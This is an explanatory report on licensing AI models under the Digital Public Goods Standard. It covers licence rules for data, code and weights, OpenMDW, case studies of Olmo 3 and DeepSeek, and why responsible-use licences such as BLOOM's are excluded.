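# Licensing AI models under the Digital Public Goods Standard

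## What the Digital Public Goods Standard is and what it means by an open licence

The Digital Public Goods Standard is a set of nine pass-or-fail requirements for open software, data, content and AI systems. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-endorsed body of governments, international organisations, non-profits and companies, uses it to decide what to list as digital public goods. These are open technologies that any country can adopt and adapt, and that serve the UN's development goals.

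Under the alliance's published rules, a model cannot join that list if its licence restricts what people may do with it, however good the reason. That excludes responsible-use licences, which ban listed harms, and company licences such as the one Meta wrote for its Llama models. Ordinary open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 are acceptable, but a model needs more than an acceptable licence on its weights (the numbers it learned in training) to qualify.

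### Who runs the standard

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study for the Asian Development Bank, traces the Digital Public Goods Alliance to a panel on digital cooperation that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2018. In its June 2019 report, the panel argued that countries should develop and share digital tools, so that they could use them at scale and stop duplicating one another's work. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and iSPIRT, an Indian think tank, started the alliance in late 2019 to put the idea into practice. By November 2026 the alliance had 60 members and counted 259 digital public goods.

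The standard uses the definition of digital public goods from the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which Guterres published in June 2020. Nordhaug (2024), in *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, restates it. Digital public goods are open-source software, open standards, open data, open AI systems ("models" in the Roadmap) and open content. They must also protect privacy, comply with the relevant laws and good practice, avoid causing harm, and contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that UN members set for 2030. The definition therefore included AI from the start, but Stinckwich and colleagues point out that the alliance developed the indicators and checks mainly around ordinary software and data, and that adapting them to AI took until 2025.

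The alliance's Secretariat maintains the text of the standard and reviews applications. A separate Standard Council decides on changes. It posts far-reaching changes on GitHub, the code-sharing site, for four weeks of public comment.

### The nine indicators

The standard grew out of a longer list. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard* page, the alliance began with 51 indicators, which it used in a preliminary review of early-grade reading projects, and refined them with outside experts. Nine remain:

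1. Relevance to the Sustainable Development Goals: the applicant shows which goals the solution advances, and how.
2. Approved open licence: the owner releases the solution under a licence that the alliance accepts.
3. Clear ownership: the applicant names the person or organisation that owns it.
4. Platform independence: if the solution depends on a component with more restrictive terms, an open alternative can replace that component without significant changes.
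5. Documentation: an outsider can learn from it how to run, use and adapt the solution.
6. Data extraction: users can move non-personal data in and out in a non-proprietary format.
7. Privacy and applicable laws: the design complies with them.
8. Open standards and best practices: the design follows the ones relevant to its field.
9. Do no harm by design: the developers have anticipated harms and taken steps to prevent them.

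An applicant must meet all nine indicators. A model with a restrictive licence or no evidence of testing for harm fails, even if it meets the other eight.

The fourth indicator also involves licensing. The alliance's *Open Software Guide*, written for software applicants, says most applications fail on this indicator. Its main example is MongoDB, a database whose versions since October 2018 do not carry an open licence that the alliance accepts. A program that runs only on a recent version may fail even if all its own code is open. To pass, the developer can rewrite the program for an open database, add a layer that lets users choose between databases, or publish a patch that shows MongoDB can be replaced. The alliance knows of no open substitute for Unity, a game engine, and expects most projects built around it to fail. Stinckwich and colleagues think this guidance fits AI imperfectly,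 because AI systems lock in their users in different ways.

The 2025 update clarified some of the indicators for AI systems. *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025), a post by the Secretariat's chief technology officer, is the most practical account of what an AI applicant must submit. Under the new minimum it sets out, developers must document the model's intended uses, performance and known weaknesses, describe where the data came from and how they processed it, and explain how they tested for bias, security and other risks.

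### From application to listing

A developer nominates a solution through an online form and supports the answers with public links to documentation in English. Two reviewers then assess the application against every indicator, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's answers to applicants. They may refer a particular indicator to an outside expert. If something is unclear, they send the developer questions, and they mark the solution "Ineligible" if the replies are still incomplete. Decisions are final, but a developer who has fixed the problem can submit a new application.

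The reviewers rely on applicants' self-reporting and assess only the design of the core solution, not how any particular ministry or hospital has deployed it. Stinckwich and colleagues regard the credibility of self-reporting as an unresolved problem for AI in particular. A listing is good evidence that two people found the licence and paperwork in order, but weaker evidence of how the model behaves, because the process does not require independent testing.

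Recognition lasts one year. The alliance then reassesses the solution against the latest version of the standard, and removes it from the registry if it no longer passes or if the owner does not respond. Changes that affect how open a solution is trigger an earlier reassessment, so a developer who moves a listed model to a more restrictive licence should expect to lose the listing.

The alliance says in *About Digital Public Goods* that the main benefit of recognition is visibility. Governments, development agencies and funders search the registry for tools to adopt or support, and can treat recognition as a sign that someone has checked the basics. Owners also join a community that meets regularly to exchange experience. Some awards and grants go only to recognised digital public goods, which may be the most concrete reason for a small team to apply.

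In July 2026 the alliance's *DPG Registry* listed three AI systems among 243 digital public goods. The foreword to the United Nations University study, published a month earlier, gave the number as zero, but the registry is the better source because it is the alliance's own record.

### What makes a licence open

Copyright normally gives only the author the right to copy, change and share a work. A licence is the author's permission for others to do some or all of these things on stated conditions. Putting files on the web does not by itself grant that permission. A model that anyone can download may still have terms that forbid much of what a health ministry or a start-up would do with it.

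The usual measure of openness is a set of four freedoms:

- to use the work for any purpose, without asking permission;
- to study how it works;
- to modify it;
- to share it, with or without changes.

The Free Software Foundation defined the four freedoms for software. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that keeps the reference list of open-source licences, now applies them to AI systems.

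The Initiative judges licences by a more detailed test, the Open Source Definition, which has ten criteria. It reviews licences with the help of the open-source legal community and labels those that pass "OSI-approved". For software, the alliance relies on the list of approved licences instead of judging licences itself. Its early post *Licensing within the digital public goods standard* explains why: vague terms confuse people who want to reuse a work, and new licences tend to make this worse because their drafters often write them for one purpose and pay too little attention to consistent wording.

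Two of the ten criteria matter most for AI models. The fifth bars licences that discriminate against any person or group. The sixth bars licences that restrict use of the work in a specific field of endeavour, and the definition gives business and genetic research as examples.

The sixth criterion has no exception for purposes that everybody condemns, which people new to the subject often find odd. Suppose a town publishes a street map and lets anyone copy, correct and reprint it, on condition that nobody uses it to plan a burglary. The licence is not open source, because the condition prohibits one use of the map. The condition also creates uncertainty for honest users. A security consultant who traces the routes a thief might take to a jeweller's shop is, on a literal reading, planning a burglary, and has to guess whether the town would object. If the town instead refused the map to anyone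 with a conviction for theft, it would break the fifth criterion. Burglary would still be a crime if the licence had no such condition.

### The parts of an AI system

For ordinary software, the licence on the source code mostly determines whether the software is openly licensed. An AI system has several parts, which Mirón Torres groups into data, code and model, and each part can have its own licence or none.

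The data are the examples on which developers train, validate and test the system. The code prepares those examples, runs the training and the tests, and later runs the finished model. The model consists of an architecture (its type and the arrangement of its layers) and parameters, mainly the weights. Training produces the weights from the data, code and architecture. The code passes data through the architecture many times and adjusts the weights a little at each step, until the outputs are close to what the developers want.

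An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer has published the training data. With the weights and a little code, a user can run the model and train it further. The user also needs the training data and training code to find out what the model learned from, or to rebuild it without some of the data. The alliance requires open terms for every part of the model, including the training data, so a developer has to choose several licences.

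Most of the difficult cases involve one of two kinds of restricted licence. A responsible AI licence, or RAIL, allows broad use of a model but bans listed harmful uses, and anyone who releases a derived model must impose the same bans. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* notes that such licences do not comply with the Open Source Initiative's rules because they discriminate against certain uses. A community licence, such as Meta's for Llama, is a company's own licence for downloadable weights, with conditions on use, scale or naming.

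### How the rules for AI took shape

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | The UN Secretary-General's Roadmap defines digital public goods and includes open AI models. |
| Spring 2023 | The alliance and UNICEF convene a community of practice on AI systems. |
| August 2024 | The community of practice sends its recommendations to the Standard Council. |
| 28 October 2024 | The Open Source Initiative releases version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. |
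| 5 November 2024 | The Standard Council publishes its proposal for AI systems and invites comments. |
| May 2025 | The alliance, having updated the standard, opens the registry to AI systems. |
| 2026 | The Secretariat reviews how the open-data clause applies to AI systems. |

In its older *Open AI Guide*, which the 2025 update superseded, the alliance told applicants that it would accept only AI models with full open licensing of both data and software while the experts deliberated.

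The community of practice, a group of more than 50 people, was willing to be somewhat more lenient about data. Gimpel's *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* reports that the group proposed a yes-or-no test of whether a model release conforms to the Open Source AI Definition, which requires open code and weights but only detailed information about the training data. The group added that developers should open as much of the data as possible, and it decided against recommending responsible AI licences. It did not reach consensus on every point, and its advice did not bind the Council.

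The Council chose the stricter option on data and proposed to keep open training data compulsory. Nordhaug, the Secretariat's chief executive, conceded that fewer AI systems might qualify as a result. The argument for the requirement was partly about consistency, because the alliance also lists open datasets as digital public goods and a more permissive rule for AI could undermine open data as a category.

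The Secretariat is now reviewing that decision. The United Nations University study recommends a way for systems trained on sensitive data to qualify with controlled access to the data. In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres replied in June 2026 that the Secretariat would not relax the standard pre-emptively, but confirmed that it was revisiting the open-data clause a year after the update. They mentioned no review of the rule on use restrictions. A developer who cannot publish training data may have reason to wait for the outcome, but one who is only choosing a licence for the weights has little reason to.

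## Checking the licence of each component of an AI system

An AI system needs acceptable terms on four components: its data, code, architecture and weights. A developer can get three of them right and still fail. In May 2025 Mirón Torres listed what the alliance accepts for each:

| Component | What it includes | What the alliance accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Datasets for training, validating and testing the system | A licence that conforms to the Open Definition |
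| Code | Scripts for data preparation, training, validation and testing; inference code, supporting libraries and tools | An OSI-approved licence |
| Architecture | The type of model, its layers and structure | An OSI-approved licence |
| Parameters | Weights, optimisers, coefficients and other hyperparameters | "OSD-conformant terms" |

The Open Definition does for data roughly what the Open Source Definition (OSD) does for software. The Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit, maintains it and keeps a list of conforming licences. "OSD-conformant terms" are terms that meet the OSD's ten criteria, even if the Open Source Initiative has not approved the document that contains them.

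### Data

To conform to the Open Definition, a licence must let anyone use, change and share the data for any purpose. The Creative Commons licences CC BY and CC BY-SA do this, as does CC0, which dedicates a work to the public domain. A licence fails if it is non-commercial, such as CC BY-NC, or limits the data to "research use only". A no-derivatives licence also fails because it doesn't let people publish a corrected or translated version.

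Licences on government data need extra checking because many countries have written their own open licences. The Digital Public Goods Alliance noted in its early post on licensing that the Open Knowledge Foundation had not approved many of these licences. A statistics office that wants to train a model on its own tables can avoid the problem by also releasing the tables under CC BY.

The rule covers validation and test data as well as training data. Developers often keep a test set secret so that no model can train on the answers. Read literally, the table would disqualify a system for a secret test set alone, although the alliance may not have had this practice in mind.

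Taneja (2024), in *Enhancing the Openness and Usability of Digital Public Goods*, explains that the alliance lets open datasets require registration or API keys and limit traffic, as long as these measures do not discriminate between users or restrict use by geography. A registration form that anyone can complete should therefore be acceptable, but not a committee that admits only accredited researchers. Taneja was writing about datasets submitted on their own, but it would be odd if the alliance treated the same files more strictly as training data.

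The alliance's *Open AI Guide* has been superseded but is still useful on evidence. It advised applicants to put the licence in the main folder of the code repository and in the website's footer, and to prove the licences of the dataset and the software separately. Its model answer paired a dataset under CC BY 4.0 with software under AGPL 3.0, an OSI-approved licence. Applicants also had to show who looks after the dataset and who owns the code. The documentation must now also explain the fields in the data and any split between training and testing.

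The Digital Public Goods Alliance has been more lenient with content collections, such as sets of schoolbooks. In version 1.1.4 of the standard, published in January 2021, it accepted CC BY-NC and CC BY-NC-SA for content but encouraged licences that allow commercial reuse. It accepted the non-commercial licences because many people can still use and adapt the material, and because publishers who have spent heavily on it are more willing to share if they keep the commercial rights. The alliance rejected no-derivatives licences because they forbid translation.

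Since 1 September 2024 the alliance has required an acceptable open licence on the whole of a dataset or content collection, so it no longer lists collections that mix open and closed material. It is unclear whether it still accepts content licensed only for non-commercial use. Taneja said that the change needed no new wording in the standard, which suggests that the old allowance for such content survived, but Nordhaug wrote two months later that only collections with "fully open licenses" were eligible. A publisher with non-commercial content should ask the Secretariat before applying. Model developers are unaffected, because their training data must meet the Open Definition in either case. A model trained on non-commercial schoolbooks would fail even if the alliance agreed to list the books.

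### Why the training data must be open

The community of practice would have accepted a detailed description of data that a developer cannot share, but Gimpel reports that many members doubted whether a system could be truly open without its data. The group therefore suggested partial measures, such as publishing a subset, a sample or synthetic data modelled on the original, or giving instructions for controlled access.

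Consistency with open datasets was one reason for the Standard Council's stricter rule. Nordhaug also argued that digital public goods differ from other open-source projects in their relevance to development goals, platform independence and design against harm, and that all three depend on the training data.

The argument for open data is strongest for platform independence. A country that adopts a model without its training data still depends on the developer, because it can fine-tune the model but cannot rebuild it. Open data also helps outsiders look for harm, such as personal information in the data or groups missing from it. The link to development goals is weaker, because a trial in clinics can show whether a tuberculosis model works even if nobody can download the X-rays it was trained on.

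Nordhaug also wanted more time before considering exceptions. The alliance needed to understand the available tools for consent, licensing and data governance, and to hear from more people in poorer countries about how much open training data matters to them.

Gimpel and Mirón Torres accept that the rule excludes "some genuinely useful systems trained on sensitive data". For example, a hospital network that trains a model on its patients' scans may break privacy law and fail the seventh indicator if it publishes the scans. If it withholds them, it fails on openness, whatever licence it chooses. In a foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues, two directors of the Asian Development Bank, a member of the alliance, warn that requiring full openness of data and weights could invite misuse and work against the public interest.

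Software lawyers disagree too about whether open AI models must come with their training data. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan, who runs the Linux Foundation's legal programmes, objects that developers often have no right to share their data, so a strict definition ends up preventing open distribution. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, sees strong arguments for treating training data as AI's equivalent of source code. On that view, a model without its data is like a program released only in compiled form, which people can run and patch but can't inspect to see how it was built.

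In an April 2026 submission to a UN dialogue on AI governance, the Digital Public Goods Alliance said that small, specialised models trained on local data meet its openness requirements more easily. This seems right. A team that photographs diseased crops with the farmers' consent can publish the photographs, but a company that trained on much of the web is unlikely to be able to clear the rights to all of its training data.

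A developer who must keep some training data closed can still seek recognition for the project's software or open datasets. The community of practice suggested encouraging AI developers to submit their open datasets separately.

### Code and architecture

Any licence approved by the Open Source Initiative passes, including MIT, Apache 2.0 and the GPL. A custom licence fails, however generous its terms, because it is not on the Initiative's list.

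The more common problem is missing code. Many developers publish only what a user needs to run the model, but the alliance also expects the scripts for preparing the data and for training and testing the model. The architecture usually consists of a code file and a configuration file in the same repository, so one licence can cover both. The applicant should check that the folder with the model files does not contain a second, more restrictive licence, which is easy to overlook when the code and the weights are on different websites.

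A licence file in each repository is the basic evidence. Applicants can add a software bill of materials, a list of the outside components that the program uses, so that reviewers can check the licences of those components too.

### Weights

Mirón Torres does not explain why the rule for weights refers to terms instead of approved licences. The most likely reason is that nobody knows for certain what law protects weights. Copyright protects human expression, but weights are numbers produced by an automated calculation. Dolan regards a file of weights as "basically data", with no copyrightable work in it. If that is correct, nobody needs a copyright licence to use the weights. Other rights may still apply, such as the database right in European law. The Open Source AI Definition also leaves open whether weights are free by nature or need a licence to make them so.

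The alliance's wording also fits the advice that many developers receive. The Secretariat used the Model Openness Framework as a main reference for its update. The framework classes weights as data, so LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI branch, recommends open data licences for them, such as CC BY 4.0 or CDLA-Permissive-2.0. The Open Source Initiative has not approved either licence. If the alliance had required an approved licence, it would have excluded developers who followed the framework exactly.

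A reviewer must therefore check what the terms permit. MIT and Apache 2.0 pass without further review because the Initiative has already tested them against the same ten criteria. CC BY 4.0 should pass because it doesn't restrict who may use the weights or for what purpose. Terms fail if they ban certain uses or exclude companies above a certain size. Releasing weights without a licence is a poor choice because, if copyright covers them, nobody else has permission to use them.

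Apache 2.0 is the safest default. Fontana recommends it, though not as the only good option, because people who work with software or models already understand it. It includes an express patent licence, which MIT lacks, but anyone who passes the weights on must keep the notices and state what they changed.

### OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW, short for Open Model, Data and Weights, partly for academic researchers who struggled to work out which licence belonged on which file. It is a single licence that covers the whole release. Version 1.0 came out in 2025 and version 1.1 on 28 May 2026.

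In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted version 1.1 of the licence to the Open Source Initiative on 13 August. The licence lets users deal in the model, data, documentation and software "without restriction", and covers copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. It places no conditions on what people do with the model's outputs. Anyone who redistributes the material must include the licence and the existing notices.

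Under a contentious clause in OpenMDW, a user who sues anyone on the ground that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. Apache 2.0 has a similar clause, but only for patents. If a programmer sued a developer because a model reproduced her code, for example, she would lose her right under OpenMDW to use the model. Fontana expects some open-source developers to think this goes too far, since many of them object to the use of their code as training data. Fontana also sees no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache 2.0. In the mailing-list discussion of *For Approval*, one participant cited the already approved OCLC-2.0 licence as a precedent. Its equivalent clause is arguably broader.

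The Initiative had not announced a decision by early December 2026. The delay may have as much to do with AI licences in general as with this clause. In another message in the *For Approval* discussion, a participant asked for specific tests that the Initiative's board could apply to OpenMDW, to two other new AI licences and to future submissions.

Companies are already using the licence without waiting for the result. Dolan counted 19 NVIDIA models under version 1.1 (including models from the Nemotron and Cosmos families), six of Arcee AI's Trinity models, and Poolside's Laguna S 2.1. ByteDance used version 1.0 for its Seed-X models.

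An applicant to the Digital Public Goods Alliance cannot yet use OpenMDW as the single licence for a whole AI system. Its terms appear to meet the Open Source Definition, and Dolan affirms that they do, so it should be acceptable for the weights. It cannot be used for the code or the architecture until the Open Source Initiative approves it, and the data needs a licence that conforms to the Open Definition. A developer who wants to use OpenMDW can apply it to the weights, license the code under Apache 2.0 and release the data under CC BY.

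### A fully open model: Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its weights, code and training data. The verdict below is based on the published rules, not on a decision by the alliance.

The weights and training code are licensed under Apache 2.0, so both pass, as does the architecture. The main training corpus, Dolma 3, is licensed under ODC-BY, an Open Data Commons licence that conforms to the Open Definition. Every component in the table therefore passes on paper.

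A licence on a web-scraped collection does not clear the rights to the individual works in it. Much of Dolma 3 consists of web pages, and most of the people who wrote them never gave the Institute a licence. ODC-BY covers rights in the database as a whole and does not change any copyright in the individual items. OpenMDW has a comparable limit, since it makes users responsible for clearing other people's rights in the material.

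It is unclear whether this matters to the alliance. A reviewer who looks for a conformant licence on the dataset will find one. But Taneja's rule requires the entire dataset to be under an acceptable open licence, and one reason for it was that users might accidentally break the terms of material they didn't realise was closed. That worry applies at least as much to a web crawl as to a mixed set of schoolbooks. The question also comes up under the seventh indicator, on applicable laws, because countries differ on whether developers may copy web pages for training.

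Olmo 3 is a strong candidate, but its owner should expect questions about the corpus. A developer training a new model could avoid such questions by using only public-domain and openly licensed works and recording the licence of each source.

### An open-weight model: DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its early models under custom terms that restricted their use. TechTarget reports that its more recent models carry the MIT licence. Under the published rules, the weights of a model with that licence pass, and so does the code that DeepSeek releases under it.

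The model as a whole fails the standard because DeepSeek has not published the training data. The missing training code would be a second reason to refuse it. A government may copy, modify and sell the model without asking permission, which is more than many company licences allow, but the alliance cannot list it, whatever licence covers the weights.

Nearly all prominent open-weight models are in this position. According to TechTarget, Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026, of which 40 were not closed. None of the 40 qualified as open-source AI, even when open data was not required.

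This affects the many small teams that build on someone else's model. Suppose a university fine-tunes a DeepSeek model on 10,000 openly licensed farming questions and publishes everything it made. Mirón Torres writes that all data used in an AI system must be open. Read literally, this rule excludes the university's model, because the DeepSeek model's original training data is not open. Stinckwich and colleagues observe that current tests are designed around a single model release and do not fully address systems assembled from several parts. A team in this situation should ask the Secretariat before spending months on an application, or start from a model with open data.

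### The AI systems on the registry

UN ODET's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report* (2026) announced the United Nations University study on 25 June. The study's summary says that "very few" AI systems meet the standard, unlike the foreword that put the number of recognised systems at zero. The study's introduction mentions a few that the alliance had "tentatively approved". The Asian Development Bank's *ADB, UN Partners Release New Research on AI Systems* also says "very few".

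The registry probably shows three because of timing. Its count dates from July 2026 at the earliest, after the study came out, and the university's rector must have written the foreword even earlier. If a few applications were close to approval in the spring, the foreword and the study could both have been accurate. The number may have changed again since, because the registry as a whole had grown by November.

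Recognition lasts a year, so by July 2026 each of the three systems should have passed a review under the 2025 update, which requires open data, OSI-approved licences for the code and architecture, and OSD-conformant terms for the weights. New applicants can filter the registry by the category "Open AI System" to find the best precedents, especially for how reviewers treat training data.

The alliance's special collection of digital public goods for AI, launched on 29 October 2026, is a different list. It is open to models, but the launch announcement describes the first entries as data infrastructure, semantic parsers, language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models. Inclusion in the collection does not mean the alliance has recognised a product as an AI system.

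## Responsible-use licences and the do-no-harm requirement

The ninth indicator requires every digital public good to do no harm by design, but none of the licences that the alliance accepts prohibits people from using a model to cause harm. Apache 2.0, for example, gives a fraudster the same rights as a clinic. The alliance's community of practice considered and rejected licences that ban harmful uses, although such a ban would seem to help meet the requirement. A developer who wants a listing therefore has to address harm by other means.

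### How BLOOM's licence works

BLOOM is a large multilingual language model from BigScience, an open research collaboration. Its licence was the first open RAIL for a model, according to the Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025), a set of seminar slides. BigScience (2022) wanted to keep the model widely available while discouraging irresponsible use.

The BLOOM licence grants permissions about as broad as those in an open-source licence. Anyone may copy, modify, sublicense and distribute the model, with no charge or time limit. An attachment lists 13 banned uses. Some are acts that almost everyone condemns, such as exploiting children or harassing people. Others cover whole areas of work, including giving medical advice and producing information for law enforcement or asylum procedures.

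Anyone who passes BLOOM on must write the licence's bans on certain uses into their own terms as "an enforceable provision" and require their users to obey them. This applies even to a company that only offers the model over the internet. It also applies to derived models, which under the licence include any model trained on BLOOM-generated text to make it perform like BLOOM. The accompanying source code is exempt from the bans.

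The remedy for breach is less clear. No clause expressly ends the copyright licence when a user ignores a ban, and the text describes that licence as irrevocable. BigScience could sue for breach of contract, or argue that its permission never covered banned uses, which would make the user a copyright infringer. A later RAIL in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, removes some doubt by making compliance with the bans "a condition to the grants". BigScience also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely. That might work for a hosted service, but BigScience has no obvious way to switch off a copy on someone else's server.

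### Two clauses against the Open Source Definition

The twelfth ban forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". This breaks the sixth criterion of the Open Source Definition, which forbids restricting use in a field of endeavour such as medicine. The ban applies even if a doctor supervises the model or a fine-tuned version performs well. A health ministry that used BLOOM to build an assistant that gave rural nurses medical advice would breach the licence, even though better health is one of the Sustainable Development Goals.

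The first ban covers any use that violates an applicable "law or regulation". A newspaper that used BLOOM to help write an article that local censors had forbidden would therefore breach the licence. Under the published rules, any one of the 13 bans is enough to fail the second indicator, so removing only the most contentious ones would not be enough to pass.

A team that fine-tunes a RAIL model must pass on the licence's bans, so its own model also fails the Standard, even if the team adds an Apache 2.0 file to the repository. The team needs either a different base model or new permission from the original licensor. Developers who train on synthetic text should also check which model generated it.

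### OpenRAIL and narrower RAILs

The RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group that has promoted these licences since 2019, wrote the naming rules. Under its *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, the prefix "Open" means the material is free of charge and users may relicense it and their derived versions as they like, provided they keep the restrictions. A final letter shows what the restrictions apply to: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. OpenRAIL-M, the best-known type, therefore restricts only the model.

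An OpenRAIL permits commercial use. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a page about a licence for code-writing models, states that research, commercial and non-commercial uses are all allowed if the licence's bans on certain uses stay in force. A RAIL without the "Open" prefix can be much narrower, and may require royalties, forbid redistribution or limit the model to research.

Both kinds of licence ban some uses, so the Digital Public Goods Alliance's reviewers disqualify both, although the difference between them matters to a start-up that wants to sell a product.

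### The case for accepting RAILs

Contractor and colleagues first set out the idea in a 2022 academic paper, *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. *Core Considerations for Exploring AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a 2023 discussion paper from the Digital Public Goods Alliance, draws on that paper to describe RAILs as a way for developers to prevent irresponsible and harmful applications of their work. The discussion paper acknowledges that every measure against harm will be incomplete, but urges people to test as many approaches as possible.

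Supporters of responsible-use licences point out that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. A model that helps chemists discover drugs might also help someone design a chemical weapon. Ethical guidelines aren't binding, and legislation tends to be late and general, whereas developers know their own model's weaknesses and can address them in a licence straight away. The Critical Science Reading Group adds that large organisations with good lawyers will comply to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and that the licences help build a culture of responsible sharing. The group presents the licences as one tool among several.

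This argument is respectable for a standard that requires projects to do no harm. The alliance already demands more than openness, so it could in principle have accepted a small loss of freedom in return for more safety.

RAILs were also popular. A 2024 paper by McDuff and colleagues, whose figures the reading group reproduces, put the RAIL share on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at 24.0%, compared with 38.1% for Apache and 17.5% for MIT. By 12 June 2025 the reading group counted 77,022 models under OpenRAIL licences, about 4% of the 1.79 million on the site. The two percentages are probably shares of different totals, because most of those 1.79 million models carried none of the common licences. Comparing RAILs with Apache is safer. The earlier count had roughly 63 RAIL models for every 100 Apache models, and the later one had 27. RAILs seem to have become less common relative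 to Apache, though their absolute number stayed large.

These counts are weak evidence that developers chose the bans on their merits. More than a third of the 2025 total carried CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the licence of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion has to keep the licence's restrictions, so the figure partly reflects the model's popularity.

### Why the community of practice refused

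Gimpel reports that some members objected to RAILs because they restrict the freedom to use a work for any purpose. RAILs do this by definition, but the alliance could still accept them, since it writes its own standard and once accepted non-commercial licences for content. The practical problems the restrictions cause are a better argument against RAILs.

Interviewee 13, one of 21 experts interviewed by Stinckwich and colleagues, works in technical development and civil society and said that open source depends on users never having to consult the rights holder. If a licence merely prohibits breaking the law, the interviewee said, users must go back and ask "which law do you mean?" The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* page in effect confirms the problem by telling people whose use is banned but probably harmless to contact the licensor. For BLOOM, the licensor is "the participants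 of BigScience", so it is unclear whom a ministry should write to.

In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion thread that BigScience opened, a researcher objected to the licence's ban on generating text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. The researcher works on hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people evade censorship, and a disclosure would defeat the purpose. A BigScience member promised to discuss the objection with colleagues.

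The community's main conclusion was that licences are the wrong tool for preventing harm because they are hard to enforce. A developer must first discover the misuse, which may happen on a private computer in another country. The reading group suggests contacting the user, then asking the hosting platform to remove the offending material, and finally going to court. Few small teams can afford to go to court, although the group hopes volunteer lawyers might help.

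The drafting adds to the difficulty. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (Mitchell, 2023) examines the clause requiring distributors to pass on the bans, which has the same wording in BLOOM's licence. The clause requires a distributor to make the bans enforceable but not to enforce them, and it doesn't specify who may enforce them. If a company fine-tunes the model and supplies it to a bank under its own contract, that contract must contain the bans. But the original developer isn't a party to the contract, so it may struggle to enforce the bans against the bank.

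Copyright also may not cover model weights at all. If it doesn't, the developer can't claim infringement and has to rely on contract, which generally binds only people who agreed to it. Interviewee 13 raised this problem for ordinary open-source licences too, but it matters less there, because users could still do nearly everything Apache 2.0 allows even if it were unenforceable on weights. If a RAIL is unenforceable, the bans that were the reason for choosing it have no legal force.

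Interviewee 11, who works in technical development and policymaking, said that RAILs have not been rigorously tested in court. This is one expert's assessment, not a survey of case law. If there are no judgments, developers have little idea whether a court would uphold the bans in these licences, though that wouldn't prove the bans invalid.

Despite this objection, a clause can deter some misuse, because a company's lawyers may advise complying with it even if no judge has considered it. But the people most likely to obey are those who already worry about lawsuits, while a scammer or a secret police force will probably ignore the licence. The reading group summarises a similar argument by Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, that powerful states and businesses will not respect a ban on harmful uses that are legal. A cautious hospital, on the other hand, may give up a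 useful and lawful project because it cannot tell whether a clause applies. Neither Gimpel nor the reading group offers data on compliance, so their accounts do not show how large either effect is.

The argument about norms is stronger, because a norm can influence people without being enforced in court. Mitchell wonders whether the drafters of OpenRAIL-M cared more about expressing ethical concern than about pursuing offenders. But a developer can express the same concern in the model's documentation without restricting anyone's rights.

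The community's remaining worry was that a RAIL would give developers a false sense of security and lead them to skip the work of making a model safe. Interviewee 11 used the same phrase about developers who assume that users are obeying the terms. Both concerns are plausible, but they are the weakest reason for excluding RAILs from the standard. The alliance could have accepted the licence and still required test results, so that no applicant could substitute one for the other. Paperwork can also create false confidence, especially when applicants report on themselves.

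The decision still seems right, because RAILs place a definite burden on honest users and nobody has measured the protection they provide. However, Stinckwich and colleagues found support for RAILs among public-interest groups, civil society and several stakeholders from developing countries, who saw them as a way to put ethical safeguards into practice. The researchers report this support only in summary, so it is hard to tell how strong it was. They conclude that RAILs can express expectations about responsible use but should complement other forms of oversight. Some interviewees from developing countries also favoured lists of prohibited uses as a minimum baseline in regulation, which could achieve some of what a RAIL attempts without affecting the licence.

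### What the alliance asks for instead

The alliance deals with harm through the seventh indicator, on privacy and applicable laws, and the ninth. Mirón Torres groups the minimum evidence on risk that an AI developer must submit under five headings:

- Proportionality: the effects on people, especially vulnerable groups, and how the team consulted those affected.
- Bias and fairness: how the team assessed fairness, and what it does to monitor and reduce bias.
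- Risks and harms: validation tests, foreseeable misuse and guardrails.
- Mitigations: checks on accuracy, robustness and security, and arrangements for oversight.
- Transparency: how the system reaches its outputs, what it tells users and whether it labels AI-generated content.

The community of practice had asked for more, including that several separate documents be compulsory, although its members worried about the burden on small teams.

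| Measure | Community of practice, 2024 | Minimum since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for bias, fairness and security, with mitigations | Required | Required |
| AI risk assessment for the intended use | Required | Recommended |
| Responsible-use guide | Required | No separate guide; the model documentation must state intended and out-of-scope uses |
| Plan for safety by design | Required | No separate plan; the evidence must cover guardrails and mitigations |
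| Carbon estimate for training | Required | Not on the list |
| Standard templates | Recommended | Any format that contains the minimum information |

The risk assessment is the most important change. In June 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) described model cards and datasheets, which document the model and its data, as mandatory, but the risk assessment as only recommended. Applicants must therefore discuss risks but need not use a recognised method to find them. As a result, applications take less work to prepare but are harder to compare.

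Mirón Torres doesn't explain why the carbon estimate disappeared, but the community had doubts about it. The figure depends heavily on the local electricity supply, and older hardware uses more energy, so the rule could have penalised small developers in poorer countries. The 2023 discussion paper had also put environmental impact outside the group's remit, because the standard covers a product's design, not its operation.

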